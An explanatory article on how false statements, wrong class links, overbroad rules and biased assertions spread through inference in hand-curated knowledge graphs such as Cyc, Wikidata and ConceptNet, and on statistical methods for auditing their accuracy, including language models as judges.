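# How errors and slanted assertions spread through inference in hand-curated knowledge graphs, and how to audit for them

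## What hand-curated knowledge graphs contain and how they draw conclusions

A knowledge graph is a collection of statements, called triples, that each link two things by a named relation, such as (lawyer, is a, profession). In a hand-curated graph, people write or check the statements, and software draws further conclusions from them. Cyc, begun in 1984, was the first large-scale attempt to do this for common sense. Wikidata, which anyone can edit, held 110 million items in July 2024.

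Conclusions can serve as premises for more conclusions, so a single mistake, or a prejudice entered as fact, can reappear in many statements that nobody wrote. Defenders of curated logic reply that people can at least inspect this damage. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), Cyc founder Doug Lenat and cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argue that people can trust even a long chain of reasoning if the software can show each step and the origin of each premise. But they concede that logic can go wrong when the chain is long and each step is only usually true.

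### A graph of twelve statements

The mechanics are easiest to follow in a graph small enough to work through by hand. Suppose an editor enters the following:

1. Every nurse is a medical professional.
2. Every doctor is a medical professional.
3. Every medical professional is a professional.
4. Every lawyer is a professional.
5. Every professional is a person.
6. Ana is a nurse.
7. Ben is a doctor.
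8. Carla is a lawyer.
9. Medical professionals have medical training.
10. Professionals get paid for their work.
11. Carla works without pay.
12. Nothing is both a person and a profession.

Statements 1 to 5 are subclass links, of the form "every A is a B". Statements 6 to 8 are instance links, which put one particular thing in a class. Together, these eight statements form the class hierarchy. Statement 12 makes two classes disjoint, meaning they cannot share a member.

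Statements 9 and 10 are default-true, meaning the software treats them as true except in known exceptions. Statement 11 is an exception to statement 10. Real graphs need default-true statements. Cycorp, the company that builds Cyc, says in its *Technology Overview* that every general statement in Cyc is either default-true or true without exception. An exception can cover a whole kind (birds fly, but penguins don't) or a single animal, such as a dog with three legs.

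Three rules are enough to get conclusions out of this graph:

- Chain rule: if every A is a B and every B is a C, then every A is a C.
- Membership rule: if x is an A and every A is a B, then x is a B.
- Inheritance rule: whatever is default-true of a class is default-true of its subclasses and its members, barring a known exception.

A first pass of these rules over the twelve stated assertions produces 11 derived ones, among them "every nurse is a professional" and "nurses have medical training". A second pass, which can also use the results of the first, adds 13 more, including "Ana is a person" and "Ana has medical training". A third pass finds nothing new. The 12 stated and 24 derived assertions together make up the closure, which is everything that follows when the rules run until they are exhausted. "Carla gets paid for her work" is missing from it, because the exception blocks it.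 (Statement 12 produces nothing here. It serves only as a check on the rest.)

The closure contains "Ana has medical training" because Ana is a nurse, every nurse is a medical professional, medical professionals have medical training, and the inheritance rule applies this to her. Those three statements and the rule form a justification, which is a minimal set that suffices for the conclusion. If any member is removed, the rest no longer suffice. A conclusion can have several justifications. If Ana also qualified as a doctor and an editor recorded it, "Ana has medical training" would have a second justification and would stay in the closure even if "Ana is a nurse" were deleted.

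A stated assertion's reach is the number of derived assertions that disappear when it is deleted. Reach varies a good deal. Deleting "Ana is a nurse" removes five of the 24 derived assertions, while deleting "every medical professional is a professional" removes 14.

A justification that rests on default-true premises is an argument rather than a proof. Lenat and Marcus illustrate this with a question that Cyc's kind of reasoning can answer: if a person sees their daughter take her first step, is that person smiling? The software assumes that the person is not smiling and combines this with six commonsense premises until it reaches a contradiction. The premises include "people love their children", "a first step is a significant accomplishment" and "when something makes you happy, you smile". Every deduction is valid, but the answer is only very probable, because some people don't love their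 children and some happy people keep a straight face.

### Five graphs and what does the inferring in each

Cyc is the most ambitious of the five graphs that matter most here. Professional ontologists, who specialise in formal description, took random passages of text and asked what a reader must already know to understand them. To understand that somebody led a horse into a barn "while its head was still wet", for example, the reader has to know that horses have heads and barns don't. The ontologists wrote each piece of knowledge in a logical language, CycL, generalised it as far as they could while keeping it true by default, and checked it by hand. Cycorp says Cyc has over 25 million stated axioms, mostly general statements and rules, and 1.5 million concepts. In *Cyc*, an obituary for the project, Liu counts 30 million rules, 200 million dollars and 2,000 person-years, and calls it a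 failure whose secrecy has left no evidence of general intelligence.

Despite the obituary, Cycorp still exists, and in 2026 it continues to offer Cyc for hospital operations and supply chains. Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025), in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, complain of restricted access and note that OpenCyc, the free version, covers only a small fraction of the whole. The last OpenCyc release, from 2012, had about 239,000 concepts and 2.1 million facts, most of them about the class hierarchy. Cycorp shut OpenCyc down around 2017.

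Cyc draws inferences using more than 1,100 special-purpose reasoners. One answers questions such as whether Austin is in the Milky Way by looking up a closure it has already computed and stored. Others solve simultaneous equations or balance chemical ones. As a last resort, Cyc also used to run a general theorem prover, which could in principle work on any statement in the language. Lenat writes that over a million queries in a row timed out on it, so the team quietly switched it off about a decade before the 2023 essay. An auditor therefore has to distinguish between what follows logically from Cyc's statements and what Cyc will conclude in practice. The answer can also depend on the context, which is a set of assertions that share assumptions, and on how Cyc weighs the arguments for and against.

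Volunteers rather than staff ontologists write Wikidata, with help from automated editing programs called bots. Most of its statements concern real-world things such as people, places and organisations. Its class hierarchy has between 115 thousand and 17 million classes, depending on how one counts, according to *Class Order Disorder in Wikidata and First Fixes* (Patel-Schneider and Doğan, 2024). Its two basic relations, "instance of" and "subclass of", have descriptions and generally agreed meanings, but no formal definitions.

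Wikidata also does not compute what follows from its statements. It can warn editors about some missing statements, such as the inverse of a relation, but users have to do any other inference in their queries. In SPARQL, the query language, the pattern `wdt:P31/wdt:P279*` asks for one instance link followed by any number of subclass links. On the small graph above, a query for persons that uses this pattern would return Ana, Ben and Carla. Without the subclass part it would return nobody, because no editor stated directly that any of them is a person. A wrong subclass link in Wikidata therefore causes errors when a query follows it, and two users can get different answers from the same data if only one of their queries does.

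ConceptNet records everyday knowledge, such as the fact that a knife is used for cutting. It grew out of Open Mind Common Sense, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that collected more than a million English facts from over 15,000 web volunteers between 1999 and 2016. It also includes expert-made sources such as the dictionary-like database WordNet. Chaudhri and colleagues still list ConceptNet among the current resources, but find its triples awkward or too weak for general-purpose knowledge. In *Lawyers are Dishonest?*, Mehrabi, Zhou and colleagues (2021) extracted more than 100,000 triples from version 5.7 using 329 words for professions, religions, origins and genders.

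Links in ConceptNet carry weights, but there is no general rule engine, so ConceptNet would not infer by itself that Ana has medical training. The programs that use ConceptNet draw the conclusions, often statistically. For example, an early companion called AnalogySpace turned the graph into a large matrix and compressed it to suggest new links for a concept based on other concepts with similar links.

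SUMO, the Suggested Upper Merged Ontology, is more like Cyc but is open source. Its core is a set of about 4,000 axioms about matters such as time, space, processes and obligations, and more specific layers cover subjects such as finance, geography and viruses. In 2011, Benzmüller and Pease's *Higher-Order Aspects and Context in SUMO* put the total at about 20,000 terms and 70,000 axioms, after ten years of development and review by a community of hundreds. SUMO is far smaller than Cyc, though it can be connected to large outside collections of facts. Automated theorem provers draw the conclusions, and a system named Sigma calls them. Sigma gives access to about 40 provers and related tools, selects axioms that look relevant to the question, and stores some conclusions in advance to save time.

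GenericsKB, published in 2020, is a borderline case because it is only partly curated. Its makers collected its English sentences from public websites rather than writing them for the purpose, and a smaller "Best" set contains those that passed a quality filter. It has no class hierarchy like Cyc's and no inference engine, so the language-processing system that reads its sentences must draw any conclusions.

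### Four ways to be wrong

Suppose that Carla does draw a salary. Then "Carla works without pay" is a false statement, the simplest kind of error. It has the slightly unusual effect of blocking a true conclusion instead of producing a false one, because without it the software would conclude that Carla gets paid. A false statement about one individual often affects little beyond that individual, but its effects spread further when a rule uses it.

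A wrong class link is usually worse. The triple (lawyer, is a, profession) from the opening paragraph is true as an instance link, since lawyer is one of the professions, much as Wikidata makes "monarch of Italy" an instance of "hereditary title". As a subclass link, however, it means that every lawyer is a profession. The membership rule then makes Carla a profession, and she inherits whatever the graph lists as true of professions by default. Patel-Schneider and Doğan attribute some of Wikidata's errors to editors who misunderstand these two relations. In the small graph the mistake shows up quickly, because Carla is also a person and statement 12 rules out being both.

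Other faults in a hierarchy are harder to see because they lie in how its builders defined the classes. The philosopher Jack Copeland objected that Cyc treated a substance as the set of all its instances. If a nugget of gold with some quartz in it counts as an instance of gold, it must also count as an instance of quartz, so two distinct substances overlap. In *CYC*, Copeland predicted that such shortcuts would make little difference while the knowledge base was small but would disrupt it as it grew. It grew from about a million axioms in 1994 to more than 24 million in 2017, but because access is so restricted, outsiders have had little chance to test his prediction.

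Errors can also come from rules that are wrong or too general. For example, the rule "whoever has medical training can perform surgery", added to the small graph, gives the right answer for Ben, if he is a surgeon, and the wrong one for Ana. Every statement used to justify the conclusion about Ana is true, so an auditor who checks only the statements, and not the rules, will miss the error.

Cyc's ontologists are always at risk of this fault because they generalise on purpose. Lenat and Marcus describe a software tool that helps them generalise a rule step by step up the hierarchy, from "different horses don't share a leg" to "different physical objects don't share physical parts". The last rule is a decent default, although two terraced houses share a wall. Their rule that saves the most statements is to assume that any two kinds of living thing are disjoint unless one is a specialisation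 of the other. For the 10,000 most common kinds, it replaces about a hundred million separate statements. The rule depends on the hierarchy being complete, so if an editor forgot to link a breed to its species, it would imply that no animal belongs to both.

The remaining fault is the slanted assertion, which presents a prejudiced or one-sided view as general fact. Mehrabi and colleagues found the triple (lawyer, related to, dishonest) in ConceptNet and a sentence in GenericsKB that calls lawyers a "registered menace to society". If an editor adds "lawyers are dishonest" to the small graph as a default-true assertion, the inheritance rule concludes that Carla is dishonest. If the graph also has a rule that dishonest people make poor witnesses, it concludes that she is a poor witness too. Nothing in the graph contradicts the assertion or either conclusion. A counterexample would do little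 to dislodge the assertion, because "lawyers are dishonest" is a generic, a general claim that gives no number, and an honest lawyer is simply recorded as an exception, like the penguin.

Slant can also come from what the editors left out. In the twelve statements, they recorded that medical professionals have training but not that lawyers also train for years. Mehrabi and colleagues treat such uneven coverage as a harm in itself, as when a graph has far fewer statements about Persians than about the British.

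## Estimating how many stated assertions are wrong

An audit of a large graph begins with a random sample, because nobody can check millions of statements by hand. People judge whether each sampled statement is true, and the share they reject estimates the share that is wrong in the whole graph. *Knowledge Graph Quality Management* (Xue and Zou, 2022) separates accuracy, the percentage of statements that are correct, from completeness, which concerns what is missing. Increasing completeness can reduce accuracy, since a graph with broader coverage is likely to contain more mistakes. Accuracy also does not measure slant by omission, since missing statements do not count against it.

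People have to judge the assertions because automatic checks catch only some errors. Melo and Paulheim's *Automatic Detection of Relation Assertion Errors and Induction of Relation Constraints* gives two wrong statements about American politicians. In the first, the president Colin Powell served is Bush, a place in Illinois. Software can reject this because a president has to be a person. In the second, the president Hillary Clinton served is George W. Bush, which is also false but breaks no rule because both are people.

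### From a sample to an interval

Suppose the judges reject 12 statements out of 400. The estimate is 3%, but another 400 statements would probably have given a slightly different number, so the auditor should report a range. A good choice is the Wilson interval. If p is the share of wrong statements in the sample, n is the sample size and z is 1.96 (for 95% confidence), the two ends of the interval are

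(p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))) / (1 + z²/n)

Here that gives about 1.7% to 5.2%. In a graph of a million statements, this means somewhere between 17,000 and 52,000 wrong ones.

The 95% means that if many auditors each drew a sample and calculated the interval this way, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate. *Credible Intervals for Knowledge Graph Accuracy Estimation* (2025) proposes a Bayesian alternative, which starts from a prior assumption about the accuracy and gives a range that has a 95% probability of containing the true value. With 400 statements and a neutral prior, the two ranges are nearly the same.

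Earlier work on graph accuracy used the simpler Wald interval, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n). For 12 errors in 400 statements it gives 1.3% to 4.7%, which is close to the Wilson interval. But it is unreliable for very accurate graphs, and a carefully curated graph may well be one. If the first 30 statements contain no errors, p is zero, the interval has no width, and the auditor concludes that the graph is perfect. The Wilson interval for the same 30 statements runs from 0 to 11%.

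Marchesin and Silvello (2024), in *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Knowledge Graph Accuracy*, ran both the Wald and Wilson methods 1,000 times on a sample of YAGO, a graph that takes much of its content from Wikipedia. In this sample, 99% of the statements are correct. Each run stopped once the margin of error fell to five percentage points either way. The Wald intervals contained the true accuracy in only 20% of runs, while the Wilson intervals contained it in more than 95% but required 23% more labour.

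The size of the graph hardly affects how many statements people have to judge. To estimate accuracy to within five percentage points when about 90% of statements were correct, Marchesin and Silvello needed around 116 statements for a graph of 1,860 statements and around 131 for a synthetic graph of over 100 million. Narrowing the margin is expensive because people have to judge many more statements. A five-point margin is of little use if only 1% to 3% of a graph is wrong, and narrowing it to half a point at a 3% error rate takes about 4,500 statements.

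The judges' own mistakes also distort the estimate. If they wrongly reject one true statement in a hundred, a graph with 1% errors will seem to have about 2%, however large the sample.

### Judging several statements about one entity

Judges spend much of their time working out which entity a statement is about. For instance, they have to establish whether a claim about Michael Jordan means the basketball player or the computer scientist. In *Efficient Knowledge Graph Accuracy Evaluation*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2019) found that people took about 45 seconds to identify an entity and about 25 to check each statement, so judging several statements about the same entity is faster. In a film graph that combines IMDb and Wikidata, judging 174 statements about 174 entities took 3.53 hours, while judging 178 statements about 24 entities took 1.4 hours. The two accuracy estimates were two percentage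 points apart and had almost the same margin of error.

In their two-stage design, the auditor first draws entities with a probability proportional to the number of statements about each, so an entity with 200 statements is ten times as likely to come up as one with 20. The auditor then draws a few statements at random from each chosen entity. The average accuracy across the chosen entities is an unbiased estimate of the whole graph's accuracy. Gao and colleagues also tried giving every entity an equal chance and judging every statement about the chosen ones. On a sample of NELL, the output of a program that reads web pages, this took 8.25 hours instead of 1.85, because the result depended too much on which large entities happened to come up.

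Sampling by entity yields less information per statement, because errors about one entity tend to occur together. If an editor has confused two people with the same name, five statements about one of them may all be wrong, and the auditor learns little from checking the fifth. Marchesin and Silvello correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of sampled statements per entity and ρ is the correlation between the correctness of statements about the same entity. They divide the sample size by the design effect to get the effective sample size, which replaces n in the Wilson formula.

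Suppose the 400 statements cover 80 entities, five each, and ρ is 0.2. The design effect is 1.8, so the sample is equivalent to only 222 independent statements, and 12 wrong ones give an interval of about 1.4% to 6.2%. At Gao and colleagues' timings, the work takes 3.8 hours instead of 7.8. To regain the original precision, the judges would need 720 statements about 144 entities, which would take 6.8 hours. With three statements per entity, they would need only 6.2 hours, so taking more statements from each entity can increase the total time.

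Ojha and Talukdar's *KGEval* (2016) saved labour in another way, by using dependencies between statements to infer whether some were correct from people's judgments of others. Marchesin and Silvello object that this inference can spread erroneous beliefs, so the audit would have the same problem as the graph.

### When a few statements support most of the conclusions

These designs all estimate the share of stated assertions that are wrong. If software draws conclusions from those assertions, users may care more about the share of conclusions affected by errors, which can be quite different.

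Suppose that a graph has a million statements and that each conclusion rests on one of them. Suppose also that 1,000 of the statements, perhaps subclass links near the top of the hierarchy, support 60% of all conclusions. If 4% of those 1,000 and 1% of the rest are wrong, the graph has 10,030 wrong statements, or 1.0% of the total. But the wrong statements affect 2.8% of conclusions (0.6 × 4% + 0.4 × 1%), assuming that within each group they support as many conclusions on average as the right ones.

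A uniform sample of 400 statements contains on average 0.4 of the 1,000 influential ones, and about two samples in three contain none. A typical sample has four wrong statements, which gives a Wilson interval of 0.4% to 2.5%. This is a good estimate of the share of statements that are wrong, but even its upper end is below the 2.8% of conclusions that are affected.

The remedy is to draw statements in proportion to their reach, the number of conclusions that depend on each. About 240 of the 400 draws then come from the influential 1,000, with a few statements drawn twice, and about 11 of the 400 (2.8%) are wrong. Gao and colleagues' first stage similarly weights each entity by the number of statements about it. In this simple case, the auditor can get the same effect without calculating reach, by drawing a conclusion at random and judging the statement behind it. Sampling by use is similar,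 except that the auditor draws from a log of answers that people received.

A statement with no consequences can never be drawn, so the sample no longer covers the whole graph. The auditor can avoid this by judging, say, 200 of the influential statements and 200 of the others. Weighting the two error rates by 60% and 40% gives the error rate for conclusions, and weighting them by 0.1% and 99.9% gives the error rate for statements. The weights are harder to calculate when each conclusion rests on several statements.

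### Published accuracy figures

Researchers who test these methods keep returning to a few samples with human labels:

| Graph | Statements judged | Judges | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| YAGO | 1,386 | Crowdworkers | 99% |
| NELL (sport) | 1,860 | Crowdworkers | 91% |
| DBpedia, October 2015 version | 9,344 | Experts and laypeople, at least three per statement | 85% |
| Film graph from IMDb and Wikidata, 2019 | 174 | Gao and colleagues' annotators | 88%, give or take 5 points |

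None of these figures covers Cyc, ConceptNet or Wikidata as a whole. The film graph comes closest to Wikidata, but its errors could equally have come from IMDb or from merging the two. YAGO, NELL and DBpedia were built mainly by extraction software, so their error rates include mistakes that a human editor might not make. Melo and Paulheim cite an estimate that 2.8% of the statements in Wikipedia, the source for DBpedia, are wrong. If that is roughly right, most of DBpedia's errors arose during extraction.

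The DBpedia sample covers only statements about particular things, such as where somebody was born, and leaves out statements about classes. Its 85% figure therefore can't be used to estimate the accuracy of subclass links, or of the general statements that make up most of Cyc.

Outsiders can't draw a random sample from all of Cyc because they don't have a list of everything in it. They could sample the last OpenCyc release, but the result would be a poor guide to the rest of Cyc. Cyc's ontologists checked their work by hand, which is a reason to expect fewer errors, but we can't work out an error rate from that.

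Deciding what to ask the judges is the hard part of auditing ConceptNet for accuracy. "People love their children" is generally true but has exceptions, so a strict judge would wrongly reject it. But if the auditor asks only whether a statement is usually true, "lawyers are dishonest" will pass whenever the judges share the prejudice. An accuracy audit therefore cannot replace a separate test for slant. For Wikidata, the auditor must decide whether to check that a statement is true or only that the reference its editor cited supports it.

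### Language models as judges

Human judgment is the main expense in estimating error rates, so researchers have tried using language models to judge the statements instead. Shami, Marchesin and Silvello (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Knowledge Graph Validation*, tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, along with GPT-4o mini, on 13,530 statements. They used F1 to score how well each model spotted false statements. F1 combines the share of false statements the model finds with the share of its rejections that are right, and a perfect score is 1.

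The models scored 0.70 to 0.90 on FactBench, where researchers had made the false statements by altering true ones. On DBpedia, where the errors were real, they scored 0.20 to 0.39, and on YAGO only 0.01 to 0.03. The YAGO sample has about 14 false statements, so if a model wrongly rejects even a few per cent of the true ones, those mistakes will far outnumber the real errors. Web search raised scores considerably on FactBench but much less on DBpedia. When testing DBpedia, Shami and colleagues removed Wikipedia pages from the search results, since checking DBpedia against its own source would be circular. A model that has memorised Wikipedia may make the check circular too, and its memory is harder to filter than search results.

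In *LLMs as Stratification Signals for KG Accuracy Evaluation*, Marchesin, Ceccarello and Silvello (2026) measured how often four open models reject true statements and accept false ones. On DBpedia, the models accepted between 52% and 75% of the true statements and rejected between 43% and 82% of the false ones. DeepSeek-V3, the largest, rejected the most false statements, but it also rejected so many true ones that its estimate of DBpedia's accuracy was 47% instead of 85%. GPT-4o did no better on DBpedia. All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025 and are far behind current ones, so error rates should be lower now.

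An automated judge in *Beyond Questions* (2026), which compares statements with retrieved text, did far better, accepting 91.5% of 7,479 statements from Wikipedia and only 2.2% of 3,065 false ones. At these rates, if it checked 1,000 statements from a graph with a 3% error rate, it would reject about 29 of the 30 wrong statements but also about 82 of the 970 right ones, so only about a quarter of its rejections would be correct. The rejected statements would be a useful list for people to check, but counting them would give a bad estimate of the error rate.

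The auditor could in principle correct for the false alarms, but if their estimate of the false-alarm rate is off by one percentage point, the estimated share of wrong assertions shifts by about a point, which is a third of the quantity they want to measure. The false statements in this test were also fairly crude, because the researchers made them by swapping in the corresponding fact about another entity, so real errors may be harder to catch.

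*Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026) compares human and model judges on a knowledge base that a language model wrote. People called four of 200 statements false (2.0%, Wilson interval 0.8% to 5.0%), and the model judge called five of 1,000 false (0.5%, Wilson interval 0.2% to 1.2%). The rates differ fourfold, but the counts of false statements are small and the intervals overlap.

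*SWORD* (2026) tested models on distorted Wikidata statements, written as sentences in several languages, and found that the models rejected factual errors inconsistently across languages. An auditor who tests a model only in English therefore can't assume it will do as well on the same graph's labels in another language.

Marchesin and colleagues gave the models a safer role, in which four models vote on every statement, software groups entities with similar votes, and people judge a sample from each group. Since the final estimate uses only the human judgments, bad votes can make the audit less efficient but do not bias it. On NELL, people had to judge an average of 54 statements instead of 116. On DBpedia, where the votes were a poor guide to accuracy, the average fell only from 224 to 195. For graphs of 20 million statements, the four models voted on just 50,000, at a cost of $34 per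 graph, and small models trained to imitate them voted on the rest. People then had 8% to 15% fewer statements to judge.

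## Calculating how far one wrong assertion spreads

How far an error spreads depends on the number of assertions behind each conclusion and the number of conclusions that rely on each assertion. An auditor can calculate both numbers when software applies logical rules. When software infers from similarity, as programs that use ConceptNet often do, there is no exact formula for the spread, and the best measurements come from protein databases.

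### Chains of premises

Suppose a conclusion rests on n premises, and each is wrong with probability e. A premise can be wrong because it is false, or because it is default-true and the case at hand is an unrecorded exception. If the errors are independent, the probability that all the premises are true is

(1 − e)^n

If errors are independent, the probability that all the premises are correct is 0.82 for ten premises with a 2% error rate and 0.37 for 100 premises with a 1% error rate. Each distinct premise counts once, even if several steps use it, so an argument that uses "Ana is a nurse" five times includes that statement's error rate only once.

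The formula gives a lower bound on the probability that the conclusion is true, because a conclusion can be true even when a premise is false. If an editor lists Ana as a doctor when she is a nurse, the software still correctly concludes that she has medical training. If p is the probability that all the premises are true, and r is the probability that the conclusion is true given that at least one premise is false, then the conclusion is true with probability p + (1 − p)r. With r = 0.5, the conclusion of the 100-premise argument is true 68% of the time instead of 37%. The value of r is close to 1 for a conclusion that is true of nearly everybody, such as "Ana has two lungs", and close to 0 for a very specific one, such as her date of birth.

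Errors are often not independent. An ontologist who misunderstands a subject may write several wrong premises about it, and these are likely to appear in the same arguments. For a given error rate, this clustering leaves more arguments free of errors, but the faulty ones contain several each. If each of ten premises has a 2% chance of being wrong, the probability that all are true is 82% when errors are independent and 98% in the extreme case where the premises are either all right or all wrong.

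An auditor who doesn't know how the errors are related can still use a bound that needs no independence:

probability that all premises are true ≥ 1 − (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ)

For ten premises with a 2% error rate each, the lower bound is 80%, so the true figure is between 80% and 98%. For 100 premises at 1% each, the lower bound is zero, so it is uninformative.

A second argument for the same conclusion helps a good deal if it is independent of the first and shares no premises with it. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that each argument has only true premises, the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). Two ten-premise arguments at 82% each give 97%, and two 100-premise arguments at 37% each give 60%. If the two ten-premise arguments share one premise, the figure falls to 95%. Adding more arguments that use the shared premise can never raise it above 98%, because they all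 fail if that premise is wrong.

### The smiling parent

Lenat and Marcus use six commonsense premises to argue that a parent who sees their daughter's first step is smiling. They give no probabilities for these premises, so the figures below are only illustrative. Each figure is the probability that a premise holds in a case like this one, given that the other five hold.

| Premise | Chance that it holds |
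|---|---|
| A1. People love their children | 98% |
| A2. People are happy to learn that someone they love has achieved something significant | 95% |
| A3. People smile when something makes them happy | 85% |
| A4. A first step is a significant achievement | 97% |
| A5. Someone who sees an event knows who did what | 99% |
| A6. A daughter is one of a person's children | 100% |

Multiplying these probabilities gives 76%, and the lower bound without assuming independence is 74%. Lenat and Marcus call the conclusion "extremely likely", and both figures are well short of that. But the 85% for A3 is perhaps a fair figure across all the things that make people happy, many of which are minor. A child's first step is a major event, and if parents who are happy about it smile 97% of the time, the product rises to 87%. Parents may also smile for other reasons, such as to encourage the child. If 40%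 of the parents for whom the argument fails smile anyway, the conclusion is true 92% of the time.

A slanted assertion here could block many conclusions. If an editor entered "men hide their feelings" as an exception to A3, the software would no longer conclude that a father is smiling at his daughter's first step, or anything else that depends on a man's happiness showing in his face.

### Arguments hundreds of steps long

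Cycorp says that Cyc typically produces chains of reasoning "hundreds or even thousands of steps long" for customers. If every step added a new premise with an independent 1% chance of error, all the premises in a 1,000-step argument would be true only about once in 23,000 times. For a 90% chance that every premise is true, the error rate would have to be below about one in 950 for an argument with 100 premises, and below about one in 9,500 for an argument with 1,000.

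Ontologists check the assertions by hand, and a software tool warns them if a new assertion seems to contradict existing ones. These checks should keep the number of false assertions down, but a default-true assertion still has exceptions after someone has checked it.

A better answer is that many of the steps are nearly certain. Cycorp gives the example of "dogs are at least partly tangible", which Cyc can infer through about a dozen class links, by way of canines, mammals and animals. None of these links is doubtful. If 90 of an argument's 100 premises are certain and the other ten have a 2% error rate, the probability that all 100 are true is 82%, the same as for the ten alone. An auditor should therefore estimate risk by counting the doubtful premises instead of all the steps.

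Cyc also looks for several arguments for each answer, as well as arguments against it. As the calculation for two arguments showed, this helps only to the extent that the arguments don't depend on the same doubtful premises. Cycorp says that over 95% of the knowledge used in a typical answer had already been in Cyc for years, about ten on average. Users have therefore had time to notice mistakes in it, but a mistake they missed may have affected many applications.

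Confirming a conclusion partway along a chain can also make the final conclusion more reliable. In a project with the Cleveland Clinic, researchers had statistical links between patients' mutations and diseases, but many of the links were spurious. Cyc looked for a causal chain that could explain each link. One chain of more than ten steps connected a mutation to early osteoporosis. It also implied that the patient would have slightly raised vitamin D, which researchers could check in the patient database. If somebody independently confirms the halfway conclusion of a ten-premise chain, the final conclusion no longer depends on the first five premises. At a 2% error rate, the remaining five are all true with probability 90%, compared with 82% for all ten.

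Lenat and Marcus don't report how often Cyc's long arguments reach false conclusions, so we can't tell how well these safeguards work together. A 1,000-step argument could hardly be useful unless nearly all its steps were close to certain. That is plausible for class links and definitions, but much less so for generalisations about how people behave.

### A wrong link in the class hierarchy

Chains show how many assertions one conclusion needs. In a class hierarchy, the bigger concern is how many conclusions one assertion supports. Suppose an editor wrongly enters "every u is a v". By the chain rule, u and all the classes below it now fall under v and all the classes above it. By the membership rule, so do all their instances. If u has D subclasses at all levels and I instances, and v has A ancestors, the wrong link adds up to

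- (D + 1) × (A + 1) class links, including the wrong link itself
- I × (A + 1) instance links

With 40 subclasses, 2,000 instances and five ancestors, this comes to 41 × 6 = 246 class links and 2,000 × 6 = 12,000 instance links. Of these 12,246 links, one class link is stated and the rest are derived, so the reach of the wrong link is 12,245.

These figures are maximums because u and v often share ancestors. Nearly everything in a large graph falls under a class such as "entity", for example. If u already fell under three of v's five ancestors before the mistake, only v and the other two ancestors are new, and the totals drop to 123 class links and 6,000 instance links. Some of the new links may also be true. If "every nurse is a surgeon" were added to the small graph, a nurse who had also qualified as a surgeon would be correctly classified by accident.

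The instances gain more than class links, because the inheritance rule also passes down whatever is true by default of v and its ancestors. If the new classes have 30 such statements in total, the 2,000 instances inherit up to 60,000 conclusions.

The formula also shows that a wrong link does the most harm above a class with many subclasses and instances, such as "gene" in Wikidata. In the small graph, "lawyer" has one instance and no subclasses, and "profession" has no ancestors, so the mistaken assertion "every lawyer is a profession" adds only one derived link. The same mistake would add thousands of links in a graph that listed every practising lawyer.

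### The reach of a general rule

Rules can have a far larger reach than class links. Cyc's rule that unrelated kinds of living thing are disjoint covers just under 50 million pairs for the 10,000 most common kinds. (Lenat and Marcus's figure of about a hundred million counts each pair twice.) The rule also applies to individuals. In their example, Cyc can infer that Bullwinkle the Moose and Mickey Mouse are different characters from the information that one is a moose and the other a mouse. Without the rule, editors would need more than 10²⁰ statements to record such facts for every pair of individuals.

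With a rule like this, a missing class link can do as much damage as a wrong one. Suppose again that u has 40 subclasses and 2,000 instances, and that v has five ancestors. This time, all the classes are kinds of living thing and every u is a v, but an editor has forgotten to add the link from u to v. If nothing else connects the two groups, the rule makes 246 pairs of classes disjoint even though one class in each pair contains the other. It also implies that none of the 2,000 instances belongs to v or any of v's ancestors, which adds 12,000 false conclusions. Without the rule, the graph would leave those questions unanswered.

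Reach measures how many conclusions depend on an assertion, not how many of them are false. If the taxon rule failed for one pair in 10,000, it would give about 5,000 wrong answers and nearly 50 million right ones, and deleting the rule would be a mistake. A false statement about a single person has far less reach, but most of the conclusions that depend on it may be false.

Dividing the number of conclusions Cyc can draw in one step of reasoning by the number of assertions stated in it gives a rough average reach. Lenat and Marcus say that Cyc could draw tens of billions of new conclusions in one step, or around a thousand for each of its some 25 million stated assertions. Cycorp puts the number of one-step conclusions in the trillions, which would be tens of thousands per assertion. Neither average is a good guide to the reach of a particular assertion, since a few general rules probably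 account for most of the total.

### Following paths through ConceptNet

A program that uses ConceptNet can look for a path between two concepts that have no direct link. For example, ConceptNet doesn't link "beach" directly to "sun", but it links "beach" to "sunbathing" and "sunbathing" to "sun". Many other paths are nonsense, and the number of paths grows roughly exponentially with their length. *Predicting ConceptNet Path Quality Using Crowdsourced Assessments of Naturalness* (Zhou, Schockaert and Shah, 2019) studies how to pick out the good ones.

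Paths through ConceptNet can be nonsensical partly because it doesn't properly separate the meanings of a word. A standard method for finding a path from "lead" to "poison" chose lead – take – give – poison, which starts from the verb "to lead", not the metal. Another cause is the vague relation "related to", which links "tire" to "spare", to "clothes" and even to "tier", which only sounds similar. Each link in a path can be acceptable while the whole path is meaningless, so checking links one at a time won't catch the problem.

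Zhou and colleagues showed people about 90,000 pairs of paths, asked which path in each pair was more natural, and used some of the answers to train a small neural network. After training on 20,000 pairs of paths between common English words, the network matched the human choice on 68% of new pairs. Guessing would match 50%, and the best of the simple methods, which picks paths whose neighbouring words have similar meanings, matched 57.5%. People often disagreed with each other, and in a separate test, always picking the majority's choice would have matched only 70% of individual answers. For "lead" and "poison", the network chose a path through "toxic" and "lethal".

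A slanted link such as (lawyer, related to, dishonest) spreads by becoming part of longer paths. Suppose that "lawyer", "dishonest" and all the concepts around them have 50 links each, and that the links form no loops. The slanted link is then part of 98 paths with two links and 7,203 paths with three. One three-link path might run from "attorney" through "lawyer" and "dishonest" to "fraud", and a program could use it as evidence that attorneys have something to do with fraud.

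Unlike a logical rule, a path doesn't commit the program to a conclusion, so the damage depends on which paths the program selects. A filter like this should remove much of the nonsense about tiers and tires. But the raters judged whether a path was natural, not whether it was true or fair, and a path from "attorney" to "fraud" may seem natural to people who know the stereotype. Zhou and colleagues didn't test for this.

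### Filling gaps from similar concepts

In *AnalogySpace*, Speer, Havasi and Lieberman (2008) use cats and dogs to explain how their program fills gaps in ConceptNet. If a graph records that both are pets with fur and a tail, and that dogs have four legs, the program can predict from the resemblance that cats have four legs too.

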